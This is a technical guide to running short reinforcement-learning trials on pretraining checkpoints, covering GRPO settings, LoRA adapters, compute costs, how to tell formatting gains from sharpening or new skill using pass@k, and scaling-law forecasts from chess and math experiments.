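For programming problems, the prompt can end with the marker that opens a Python code block, as in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, so that the model writes code straight away. The grader runs everything up to the closing marker against the tests in an isolated environment, with a time limit in case the program never finishes.

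A response ends when the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches the length limit. Bansal and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, which is plenty for grade-school problems. The developer should plot the share of responses that hit the limit and read some of them. If they break off partway through sensible reasoning, the limit is too low, and the grader is marking unfinished solutions as wrong. If they contain only repetition or invented questions, a higher limit would just waste computing.

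Standard GRPO divides by response length, which favours long wrong answers, so longer responses don't prove better reasoning. Each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that it would get in a 200-token one. Liu and colleagues saw responses keep growing after reward growth had slowed. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the one in verl, the library that Bansal and colleagues used. Removing the division requires no extra compute.

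### A worked configuration

Bansal and colleagues used the settings below for direct RL on grade-school problems. The last column describes the usual symptoms of a bad value.

| Setting | Value | What it controls | Signs of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per step | 512 | How many problems each step draws on | Too low: reward jumps up and down between steps |
| Rollouts per problem | 32 | The chance that a group contains a correct answer | Too low: most groups have identical rewards, and the curve stays flat |
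| Learning rate | 0.000001 | The size of each change to the weights | Too high: reward rises, then collapses into gibberish. Too low: nothing changes |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | The strength of the pull back towards the starting checkpoint | Too high: reward levels off early and responses hardly change. Too low: sudden collapse |
| Format reward | 0.1 | Credit for presenting the answer correctly | Too high: total reward rises while the share of correct answers stays flat |
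| Passes through the problems | 10 | How often the model trains on each problem | Too many: training reward rises while reward on new problems stalls |

At 16,384 rollouts per step, one pass through the problems takes about 156 steps. A run of a few hundred steps would therefore finish only one or two of the ten passes, giving the model much less opportunity to memorise answers.

GRPO penalizes the model for moving away from the reference copy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Chen, Min and colleagues compared three settings on Qwen2.5-7B: no penalty, a fixed coefficient of 0.001, and a coefficient that fell smoothly from 0.001 to zero. The falling coefficient worked best. They explain that the penalty prevents collapse early in training but later holds the model back. A short run mostly covers the early part, so a fixed coefficient of 0.001 is a reasonable choice.

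They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards early on but worse results later. At 1.2, responses lengthened quickly and the model scored best on AIME 2024, though they warn that high temperatures can produce gibberish. A developer who tunes the temperature on short runs will tend to pick a low value and may miss the gains from more varied attempts. Shen and colleagues used 1.0, which is a sensible compromise for a checkpoint whose output is still fragile.

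Chen, Min and colleagues got higher test scores when every update used only rollouts from the current model. Bansal and colleagues split their batches of 512 into mini-batches of 128, which implies four updates per step. By the fourth, the rollouts are stale because the weights have changed since they were generated. Shen and colleagues set both the batch and mini-batch sizes to 256 problems, so each batch gave a single update.

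The developer can tune these settings on one checkpoint from the middle of pretraining and then use them for all the others. It's worth repeating a few runs at a second learning rate, perhaps three times higher. If the two rates rank the checkpoints differently, neither ranking is reliable.

### Five rollouts or 64

Early checkpoints rarely find correct answers, and sampling more rollouts per problem might help. Bansal and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. They sampled 64 answers to each grade-school training problem and labeled problems with 16 or more correct answers easy and those with 8 or fewer hard. The hard group stood in for the problems an early checkpoint faces. They drew 10,000 problems from each group, then trained with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem until the score on held-out problems stopped improving.

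Training with 64 rollouts per problem and training with 5 led to similar scores on GSM8K. The model learned more from each problem and needed fewer steps with 64 rollouts, but training with 5 used much less compute. The advantage of using 5 was clearest in pass@8 after training on the hard problems.

Suppose the model solves each problem 2% of the time and the budget allows 640 rollouts, so about 13 will be correct. If the run uses 10 problems with 64 rollouts each, about 7 problems will have at least one correct solution, compared with about 12 if it uses 128 problems with 5 rollouts each. Using more problems with fewer rollouts each therefore gives the model more varied solutions to learn from.

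Chen, Min and colleagues recommend the opposite, since 64 rollouts per problem clearly beat 8 in their runs on Qwen2.5-7B. But with the same number of problems per step, 64 rollouts take eight times as much sampling, so 8 could still give more improvement for the same compute. For a short run with a fixed budget and plenty of problems, 5 to 16 rollouts per problem is a sensible range. More make sense when good problems are scarce, as with a specialised skill that has only a few hundred checkable tasks.

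### Training a small adapter

An ordinary run changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small add-on, or adapter. For each weight matrix W, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. At rank 1, the adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights.

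Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in RL on GSM8K and MATH. The experiments used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen models' pretraining data makes it harder to see what RL adds. Larger-scale runs on the base version of Qwen3-8B gave the same result, and both methods produced longer reasoning with backtracking and checking. The best learning rate for the adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers, so a developer should at least include the MLP layers.

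The company attributes the result to how little information RL provides. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per rollout. The company's MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many weights. The information from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would also fit in a low-rank adapter, and the company predicts that such an adapter could reproduce that model's result.

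*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, training as few as 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. This brought the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to about 91% on GSM8K after three passes through the training problems, while SFT with 13 numbers reached only 83%. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The second figure is the one *SimpleRL-Zoo* reported for the base model. The improvement could therefore be 15 points or less than 4. Either way, 26 bytes can't hold much new arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do nearly all of this.

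Adapters save less compute in RL than in SFT. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full training's. But much of the compute in an RL run goes into generating rollouts, and an adapter doesn't reduce that part. Shen and colleagues count ten operations per weight for each rollout token: two to generate it, two to run the reference copy and six to train on it. If LoRA cuts only the training operations by a third, the total falls from ten to eight. Dropping the KL penalty would save about as much, because the run would no longer need the reference copy.

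The larger benefit is in memory, because several adapters can share one frozen copy of the model. A developer can run several seeds from the same checkpoint side by side, though different checkpoints still need separate copies. The main risk is that the evidence comes from fully pretrained models. An early checkpoint may have more to learn, so it's safer to run one early and one late checkpoint with and without adapters before relying on them. The learning rate also needs care. Morris and colleagues tried seven values for each adapter size and averaged three seeds, or 21 runs per result, and a search on that scale could easily use more compute than the adapter saves.

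### What a run costs

Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps of RL on a chess model with 50 million weights take about 160 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU. Each step used 256 puzzles and 8 rollouts per puzzle, for a total of about 4.1 million rollouts. A 200-step run with the same settings would take about 16 GPU-hours. Testing six checkpoints with four seeds each would take about 384 GPU-hours, or about $768 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own runs.

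Multiplying by model size can greatly overestimate GPU-hours, even though the operation count, at ten per weight, grows in proportion to size. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours for the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Scaling by the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base predicts about 2.8 million, which is more than 27 times too high.

Part of the error arises because DeepSeek-V3-Base uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token. Using that figure lowers the estimate to about 154,000 GPU-hours. This is much closer, but partly by luck, because the GPUs were different and DeepSeek's rollouts could run to 65,536 tokens late in training, compared with a limit of 3,072 for the chess models.

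Small models also use GPUs inefficiently. Even if every chess rollout had run to the length limit, the 160 GPU-hours would average about 11 trillion operations per second on each GPU, roughly 1% of an H200's peak speed. The rest of the time went on things like moving data and waiting for the longest response in a batch. A larger model keeps the GPU busier, so the GPU-hours needed at first grow more slowly than the model's size. Once the model has to be spread over many GPUs, communication between them adds time. Shen and colleagues caution that equal numbers of operations do not mean equal running time.

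A previous run of similar size can help estimate the compute needed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight A100s, an older GPU, or 216 GPU-hours. The best estimate comes from timing ten steps on the checkpoint itself and multiplying up to the planned number of steps, with a margin because responses may lengthen during training.

### Seeds, steps and a written stopping rule

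RL tends to gain more per unit of computing early in a run. Shen and colleagues fitted a rule in which, until scores level off, each tenfold increase in RL computing adds about the same number of points. If the rule held from step 20, going from 20 to 200 steps would add about as much as going from 200 to 2,000. But their models had SFT before RL, and scores can stay flat at first when RL starts directly from a base model. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, improved suddenly on Countdown around step 30. A budget of 200 to 300 steps leaves room for a jump like that, but not for the late ones in DeepSeek's run.

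The developer should write down the budget before the first run. One workable plan is to train every checkpoint for 200 steps, with 256 problems per step, 8 rollouts per problem and four seeds. Fixing the number of rollouts is fairer than fixing the number of tokens, because a token budget would give fewer attempts to a checkpoint that writes long responses. Scores at steps 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 show how performance changes during training. The result is the average of the four seeds at step 200, reported alongside each seed's score. Using the best score from any step would favor runs with lucky scores. On a test of 500 problems with one attempt each, a model with a true accuracy of 20% will often score two percentage points higher or lower by chance.

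The rule should also cover failures. A crashed machine or a broken grader justifies a restart, but if the model collapses into repetition, the developer should report that as a result with the others. Extending a run because its curve is still rising gives the most promising checkpoints more training than the rest, so it is a mistake unless every checkpoint gets the same extension.

Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving, so that unfinished training would not explain differences between checkpoints. Short runs can't rule that out, and they probably also understate how far apart the checkpoints are. If later checkpoints improve faster under RL, as Shen and colleagues found, the gap between early and late ones would keep widening after a short run ended. Training one checkpoint, chosen in advance, for ten times as long would give the developer a rough idea of how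 much improvement the short runs on the others miss.

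## Telling new skill from sharper sampling and better formatting

When a run raises a checkpoint's pass@1 from 6% to 24%, the model may have learned to mark its final answer, started using a good method more often, or started writing solutions it almost never wrote before. Learning to mark answers has little to do with reasoning. If the model uses a good method more often, the checkpoint already had the skill but used it unreliably. Solutions that were almost absent before are harder to interpret, because RL may have taught them or may have drawn on an ability the checkpoint already had but rarely showed. A developer can distinguish these changes fairly well with extra sampling and careful grading.

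### Dividing a gain into parts

Pass@1 can rise because more attempts end in an answer or because more of those answers are right. If f is the share of attempts that finish and a is the share of finished attempts that are correct, pass@1 is f × a. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, uses this to divide the change between a model before RL (subscript 0) and after it (subscript 1):

$$\Delta\,\text{pass@1} = (f_1 - f_0)\,a_1 + f_0\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

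The first term is the gain from finishing and the second is the gain from reliability. Suppose a checkpoint finishes 50% of its attempts and gets 40% of those right, for a pass@1 of 20%. After RL it finishes 90% and gets 50% of those right, for a pass@1 of 45%. Finishing accounts for 20 points of the gain and reliability for 5 if the extra finished attempts are valued at the new accuracy, or 16 and 9 if they are valued at the old accuracy. Either version works if the developer uses the same one for every checkpoint.

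Yang counts an attempt as finished if the model stops within the token limit. Base checkpoints often stop in the wrong place, so for them it makes more sense to count an attempt as finished if the grader can find a final answer in it.

Neither term shows whether the model now solves problems that it could not solve before. Yang separates the contribution of such problems from the other two terms and calls it reach. The calculation adds up the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracts the base model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

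The subtraction matters because eight attempts can easily miss a problem that a model solves occasionally. In Yang's comparisons on physics problems, trained models solved 128 that their bases had failed in all eight attempts, and the bases solved 153 that the trained models had failed in all eight. Yang gave four of the bases 56 more attempts per problem on 121 of those that only the trained models had solved, and they solved 87. A developer who counts only the problems a trained model newly solves will therefore see apparent new skills in almost any run.

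### How much of a gain is finished answers

Yang applied the method to 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, all trained with RL from models that already wrote long reasoning. When the token limit was about 4,000 or 8,000, the starting models often ran out of room, and finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Giving the starting models more tokens closed much of the gap without any training. On the problems where RL had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens.

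Yang also ran a small experiment of up to 60 updates on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's score on new physics problems rose from 16% to 26% because it finished more of its answers. Its accuracy on finished answers did not improve. The run was shorter than most that a developer would use on checkpoints, and without the finishing rate, the result would look like a real improvement in physics. But the model had already had extensive reasoning training, and a raw checkpoint has different problems with finishing.

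*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports results for a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Among problems that the model solved 1 to 25 times in 256 attempts, those with a larger share of attempts without a final answer tended to gain more from RL, though the correlation was weak (0.26). Because this only compares problems with each other, the correlation could be zero even if formatting had caused much of the average gain, provided RL fixed unfinished answers equally on every problem. Finding formatting's share requires the division above.

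RL can also make a model less likely to finish within a token limit. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, trained with RL directly from Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write longer solutions, and Yang found that the share finished within 2,000 tokens dropped from 98% to 65%. Testing at that limit can make the trained model look worse than it is, so the test limit should be at least as high as the training limit.

Another way to measure the effect of formatting is to run RL with a reward for format alone. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding any boxed answer produced nearly half the gain of rewarding correct answers. That is an upper estimate of how much better formatting contributed, because rewarding format can also change the style of the solutions.

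Strict graders can make a change in notation look like a new skill. The largest model in Yang's study appeared to solve nine physics problems, several times each, that its base always got wrong. On six of them, its answers differed from the base's only in form. With a more lenient grader, the model's measured reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4. Newly solved problems are therefore worth reading one by one, which is practical because there are usually few of them.

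### The base model catches up with more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues argue that RL gives a model no reasoning ability its base lacks. They compared pass@k before and after RL on six math tests, with k up to 128 on most of them and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC contests. Most of the trained models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and had RL applied directly to the base model, with no format reward. Their bases were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models.

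The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

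Sharpening is a rise in pass@1 with little or no rise in pass@k at large k. In expansion, pass@k at large k rises too.

Some of the base's successes at large k are probably guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random picks have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the base still overtook the trained model on the 18 that remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, where the sample was tiny, the counts were five of six and four of six. The base also overtook the trained model in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests, although the programming models had SFT before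 RL.

The most useful results for short runs come from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. The researchers trained on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and held out 821 others for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
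|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps used about 154,000 rollouts, which is within the budget of a short run. They produced 14.9 points of the model's eventual 18.1-point gain on new problems, while pass@256 hardly moved. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. In this experiment, a short run would have shown most of the sharpening and little of the later drop in pass@256.

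The MATH-500 columns also show how easily better formatting can be mistaken for new skill. Qwen2.5-7B scores 34.5% before training, but *SimpleRL-Zoo* reported 64.6% for the same base on the same test. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base no solved examples and note that its responses were often badly formatted or nonsensical. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference, but a better prompt would probably have removed much of the 40-point gain. The poor prompt matters far less at 256 attempts, because a few well-formed answers are enough.

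Bansal and colleagues name two other papers that argue for the sharpening view, *The Invisible Leash* by Fang Wu and colleagues and *Reasoning with Sampling* by Karan and Du, both from 2025. Yang describes the second as reproducing much of RL's gain without RL, by changing how the model samples. Its method, power sampling, raises the model's probabilities to a power greater than one, so that likely answers become likelier.

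### Early checkpoints and longer training

Bansal and colleagues found expansion when they ran RL directly on early checkpoints, the case closest to a checkpoint test. On GSM8K, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they ran SFT first, it raised pass@32 a lot, and the later RL raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@32 slightly. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left the model little to discover during RL, and they conclude that sharpening comes from the SFT stage.

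That conclusion goes too far, because the math models in the Yue study had no SFT and still showed sharpening. A better explanation may be how much room the base has to improve. Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, whereas Bansal's earliest useful checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K on a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with generated problems fit this account, since RL raised pass@128 only on problems longer than those in pretraining. Qwen's pretraining text may also have included many worked solutions, which would act much like SFT.

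The choice of k also affects whether a gain looks like expansion. If a checkpoint solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts and RL raises that to 2%, pass@32 rises from about 6% to 48%, which looks like expansion. But the checkpoint would have solved the problem within 1,024 attempts 87% of the time, so at that k most of the expansion disappears. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, and the base models in the other study often needed more attempts than that to catch up, so the two sets of results may partly describe the same change measured at different values of k.

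Even a rise in pass@32 can come from formatting. Suppose a checkpoint finds the right answer to a problem in 3% of its attempts, but 70% of its attempts, right or wrong, contain no answer the grader can find. Its measured success rate is then 0.9%, and its pass@32 is 25%. If RL fixes only the formatting, pass@32 rises to 62%. Bansal and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the untrained checkpoints eight solved examples, but they did not report unfinished answers separately. The expansion also appeared only with some seeds at the earliest checkpoints.

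Another reply is that most RL runs are too short to show expansion. Yang notes that *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged RL, reports that longer training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's own test of a successor model, ProRL v2, which had 3,000 steps of RL, gives limited support. At its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole physics gain came from finishing more answers. Across 16 models in the same study, the number of training steps barely correlated with reach (0.13). Still, ProRL v2 made two of the five physics discoveries that held up among the 144 Yang checked. The question remains open for raw checkpoints, because these models all started from bases with extensive reasoning training and eight attempts per problem is a small sample.

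### Easy and hard chess puzzles

Chess makes it possible to see what RL does to individual decisions, because every position has a fixed list of legal moves and each puzzle has one best move. Shen and colleagues measured the probability that a 50-million-weight chess model gave to every move, before and during RL, by sampling 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. They then sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. These were the main categories:

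| Change | Correct move before RL | What RL did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move amplified | Among the three most likely moves | Kept it there and raised its probability |
| Correct move raised from the tail | Outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | Brought it into the top three |
| Wrong move reinforced | Outside the top three | Left it outside and raised the probability of the wrong move that the model had preferred |

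On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that the model had considered unlikely, but it also reinforced more wrong ones. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, although a different wrong move kept a large share.

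Uniform sharpening would not produce this. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The correct move therefore becomes less likely if the model ranked it second or third. Shen and colleagues looked for the single power that best turned the model's probabilities before RL into those afterwards. After 750 steps the best power was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the probabilities on average, but that power explained only 17% of the difference between the two sets.

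The mixture also helps explain why pass@16 was nearly flat for the larger models while pass@1 kept rising. RL made rarely sampled correct moves more likely on some puzzles and reinforced wrong moves on others, so the gains and losses in pass@16 can offset each other.

These results conflict less with the sharpening view than they seem to. A model sampled 32 times would choose a move with a 4% probability at least once in 73% of cases. Much of what Shen and colleagues call tail discovery could therefore count as sharpening in a comparison at large k. Their models also had SFT before RL, so the proportions may differ in direct RL.

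### Why sharpening counts as latent capability

Sharpening is most of what a short RL run is meant to detect when the goal is to test a checkpoint, though it is a disappointing result for someone who wants to know whether RL creates new reasoning. If RL turns a method that the model rarely uses into one that it uses in most attempts, the run has measured latent capability that prompting missed. The model's pass@256 may be unchanged, but few people would sample 256 answers to each question, and without an answer key they would not know which one to keep.

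The change in the model's behaviour can be small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that direct GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 84.4%, although the base and trained models had the same most likely next token at about 96% of positions. Changing a few choices per solution may be enough to turn an occasional success into a usual one, and a short run is long enough to make those changes.

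Even when a short run sharpens the model's sampling, its score is only a lower bound on the checkpoint's ability. In the GRPO run on Omni-MATH, the base could solve 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, but after 450 steps the trained model solved only 28% on a single attempt. With each of five other RL algorithms, the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base's pass@256 also stayed above 40 points. A developer should therefore treat the base's pass@k as extra evidence about the checkpoint. If the base solves a problem several times in 256 attempts, with sound reasoning, that problem is within its reach even if the short run did not train it to solve the problem reliably.

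Sharpening does not teach a model actions it almost never takes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a run learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and that the number needed can be calculated before training. Yang saw a similar limit in practice. Training repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve results on 293 other hard problems or a held-out set.

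SFT on a stronger model's solutions can fill some of these gaps. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher at every k after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, while RL on the same base raised scores only at low k.

RL can also hide a skill that the base model had. The trained Qwen2.5-7B failed four AIME problems that its base could sometimes solve, and Shen and colleagues found that wrong moves became more likely on hard puzzles. A fall in pass@k during a checkpoint test is therefore a reason to keep the base model's successes in the record, since the developer wants to know what the checkpoint could do and the trained model no longer shows all of it.

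### What to report

Each result should include pass@1, pass@k at k = 32 or higher, and the share of unfinished answers, all measured before and after the run with the same grader and token limit. Accuracy among finished answers can be calculated from pass@1 and the unfinished share. The table shows three invented checkpoints whose pass@1 rises from 6% to 24%.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) | Unfinished answers (%) | Accuracy of finished answers (%) | Likely cause |
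|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 → 24 | 50 → 52 | 70 → 4 | 20 → 25 | Mostly formatting |
| B | 6 → 24 | 50 → 49 | 10 → 4 | 7 → 25 | Sharpening |
| C | 6 → 24 | 30 → 50 | 10 → 4 | 7 → 25 | Expansion, or sharpening of very rare successes |

For checkpoint A, finishing accounts for 16.5 of the 18 points and reliability for 1.5. For B and C, reliability accounts for 16.5 and finishing for 1.5. A developer who saw only pass@1 would rank the three checkpoints as equal, although A's finished answers were already nearly as accurate before training as after it.

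Problems the model newly finishes are often harder than those it finished before. This lowers accuracy among finished answers and can hide a real improvement. Yang therefore also compares the two models on only the problems both finish. With checkpoints, this comparison works only if the untrained model finishes a fair number of its attempts. If it finishes hardly any, the developer should first improve the prompt or the grader.

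The extra sampling takes little compute. Testing 500 problems with 128 attempts each takes 64,000 rollouts, or 128,000 for tests before and after training. A run of 200 steps, with 256 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, uses about 410,000 rollouts. By Shen and colleagues' count of operations, the two tests would add about 6% to the run's compute if the responses were of similar length.

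When a test is saturated, as MATH-500 is for Qwen2.5-7B at 256 attempts, pass@k can't rise, so a flat score doesn't show whether training added skill. A harder test, on which the base model scores perhaps 20% to 70% at the largest k, leaves room for the score to move in either direction. If only the trained model solves a problem, the developer should sample the base model another few hundred times before counting the solution as new skill, and then read the solutions.

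## Estimating from a short run what a longer one would reach

A 200-step run shows what a checkpoint scores after 200 steps, but a developer may want to know what it would score after 2,000 or 20,000. The obvious method is to fit a curve to the early scores and extend it. This works fairly well over short distances but becomes guesswork at ten or a hundred times the length of the original run. It fails altogether on tasks where the score stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then jumps.

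### A law from 36 chess runs

Shen and colleagues used their chess experiments to find such a curve and link it to pretraining. Chess suited them because small models can learn to play it, a program can check every move, and they could control each model's training data. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then ran RL on four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations.

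Every checkpoint first went through SFT on 33,000 chess puzzles. Each example listed possible continuations in chess notation as its reasoning, then gave an answer. The checkpoint then went through 1,000 to 5,000 steps of GRPO on puzzles it played one move at a time, with the program supplying the opponent's replies. It earned a reward of 1 only if it got every move right.

For each run, the researchers plotted pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty against the logarithm of the compute spent on RL, and fitted a straight line. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted the line's height and slope, and arrived at this law:

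$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

R is pass@1 after RL, and C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference budget of 10²⁰ operations. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in games it has not seen. The function f converts this loss into a score at the reference budget. N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and g gives the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

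The fitted version of f is roughly 0.031 + 130e^(−12.85L), which rises steeply as the loss falls. Lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from 14% to 24%. Checkpoints with lower loss almost always scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at a budget of 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Scores from before RL followed the loss less closely, and an exponential curve explained 70% of their variation, compared with 98% at the reference budget. A score from very early in RL is a noisier guide to a checkpoint's eventual rank than the loss is.

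The slope depended mostly on the amount of pretraining data, and its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out each time, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, and ten times as many weights added 0.4 to 1.4.

They also tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit. When they left out one run at a time, the typical error in that run's predicted score was about 1 point using its measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss too. When they left out a whole model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, so the law was least accurate for a model larger than any in the fit.

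The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the score at the reference budget of 10²⁰ operations comes from the fitted line even when no real run reached that budget. For the small models, that score is an extrapolation, since 5,000 steps on the 20-million-weight model would use less than 10¹⁹ operations even if every response ran to the length limit.

The slopes also depend on the test. On the easiest puzzles, the largest and best-pretrained models were already close to a perfect score, so their lines were nearly flat. A developer who measured slopes on an easy test could conclude that the best checkpoints learn slowest. Shen and colleagues describe the law as a local approximation for tests on which the models are still improving, and they say the slope is harder to predict than the score.

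### The same pattern in a math model

Shen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter math model is a test of whether the pattern holds outside chess. Web pages about mathematics made up 70% of its pretraining text. The researchers took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each one for another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. They then ran one pass of SFT on about 860,000 worked solutions, followed by up to 3,000 steps of GRPO with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem.

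The checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the relationship tightened as RL went on. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. The researchers call this a qualitative case study, and it is weaker evidence than the chess experiments. All 14 checkpoints come from one model, whose loss falls as its token count rises, so the experiment can't separate the effects of loss and token count or test the part of the law that depends on model size.

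Neither experiment used direct RL, whose curves may be less regular, especially in the first hundred steps.

### Two checkpoints that change places

A slope can add information that a single score lacks. Suppose a developer runs RL on checkpoints A and B and measures pass@1 after 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations. For a 50-million-weight chess model with responses at the length limit, these budgets would allow about 32 and 320 steps at Shen and colleagues' settings.

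| RL compute (operations) | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷, measured | 10% | 8% |
| 10¹⁸, measured | 14% | 15% |
| 10¹⁹, extrapolated | 18% | 22% |
| 10²⁰, extrapolated | 22% | 29% |

A gains 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute and B gains 7. If both lines continue, A reaches 22% at 10²⁰ operations and B reaches 29%, so the ranking at the smallest budget was wrong. The lines cross at about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a developer who stopped before that point would have picked A.

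The forecast is much less certain than the table suggests. If each score comes from 500 problems with one attempt per problem, its standard error is about 1.2 to 1.6 points. Extending the line by two more factors of ten multiplies those errors, so B's forecast lead of 7 points has a standard error of about 7.6. More seeds would reduce it, as would more attempts per problem (Shen and colleagues used 16 in their math experiment).

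Slopes that differ this much should also be uncommon among checkpoints of the same model. Under the chess law, changing the slope by 3 points per tenfold increase takes roughly 60 times as many pretraining tokens. Doubling the tokens changes it by only about half a point, which a short run could not detect. Large differences are more plausible between models trained on different data, or between checkpoints from before and after a change in the data mixture.

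### Why a short run can't show the ceiling

A straight line against the logarithm of compute can't go on forever, because no score exceeds 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the budget at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Shen and colleagues derived their straight line from this formula to approximate the curve before it flattens.

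When the budget is far below C_mid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B. A model with a high ceiling and a distant midpoint can then score almost the same as one with a low ceiling and a near midpoint. The table shows two invented models that both start at 5%, with B equal to 1. Model 1 has a ceiling of 45% and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 steps. Model 2 has a ceiling of 85% and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 steps.

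| RL steps | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 200 | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| 2,000 | 31.7% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 | 43.1% | 77.7% |

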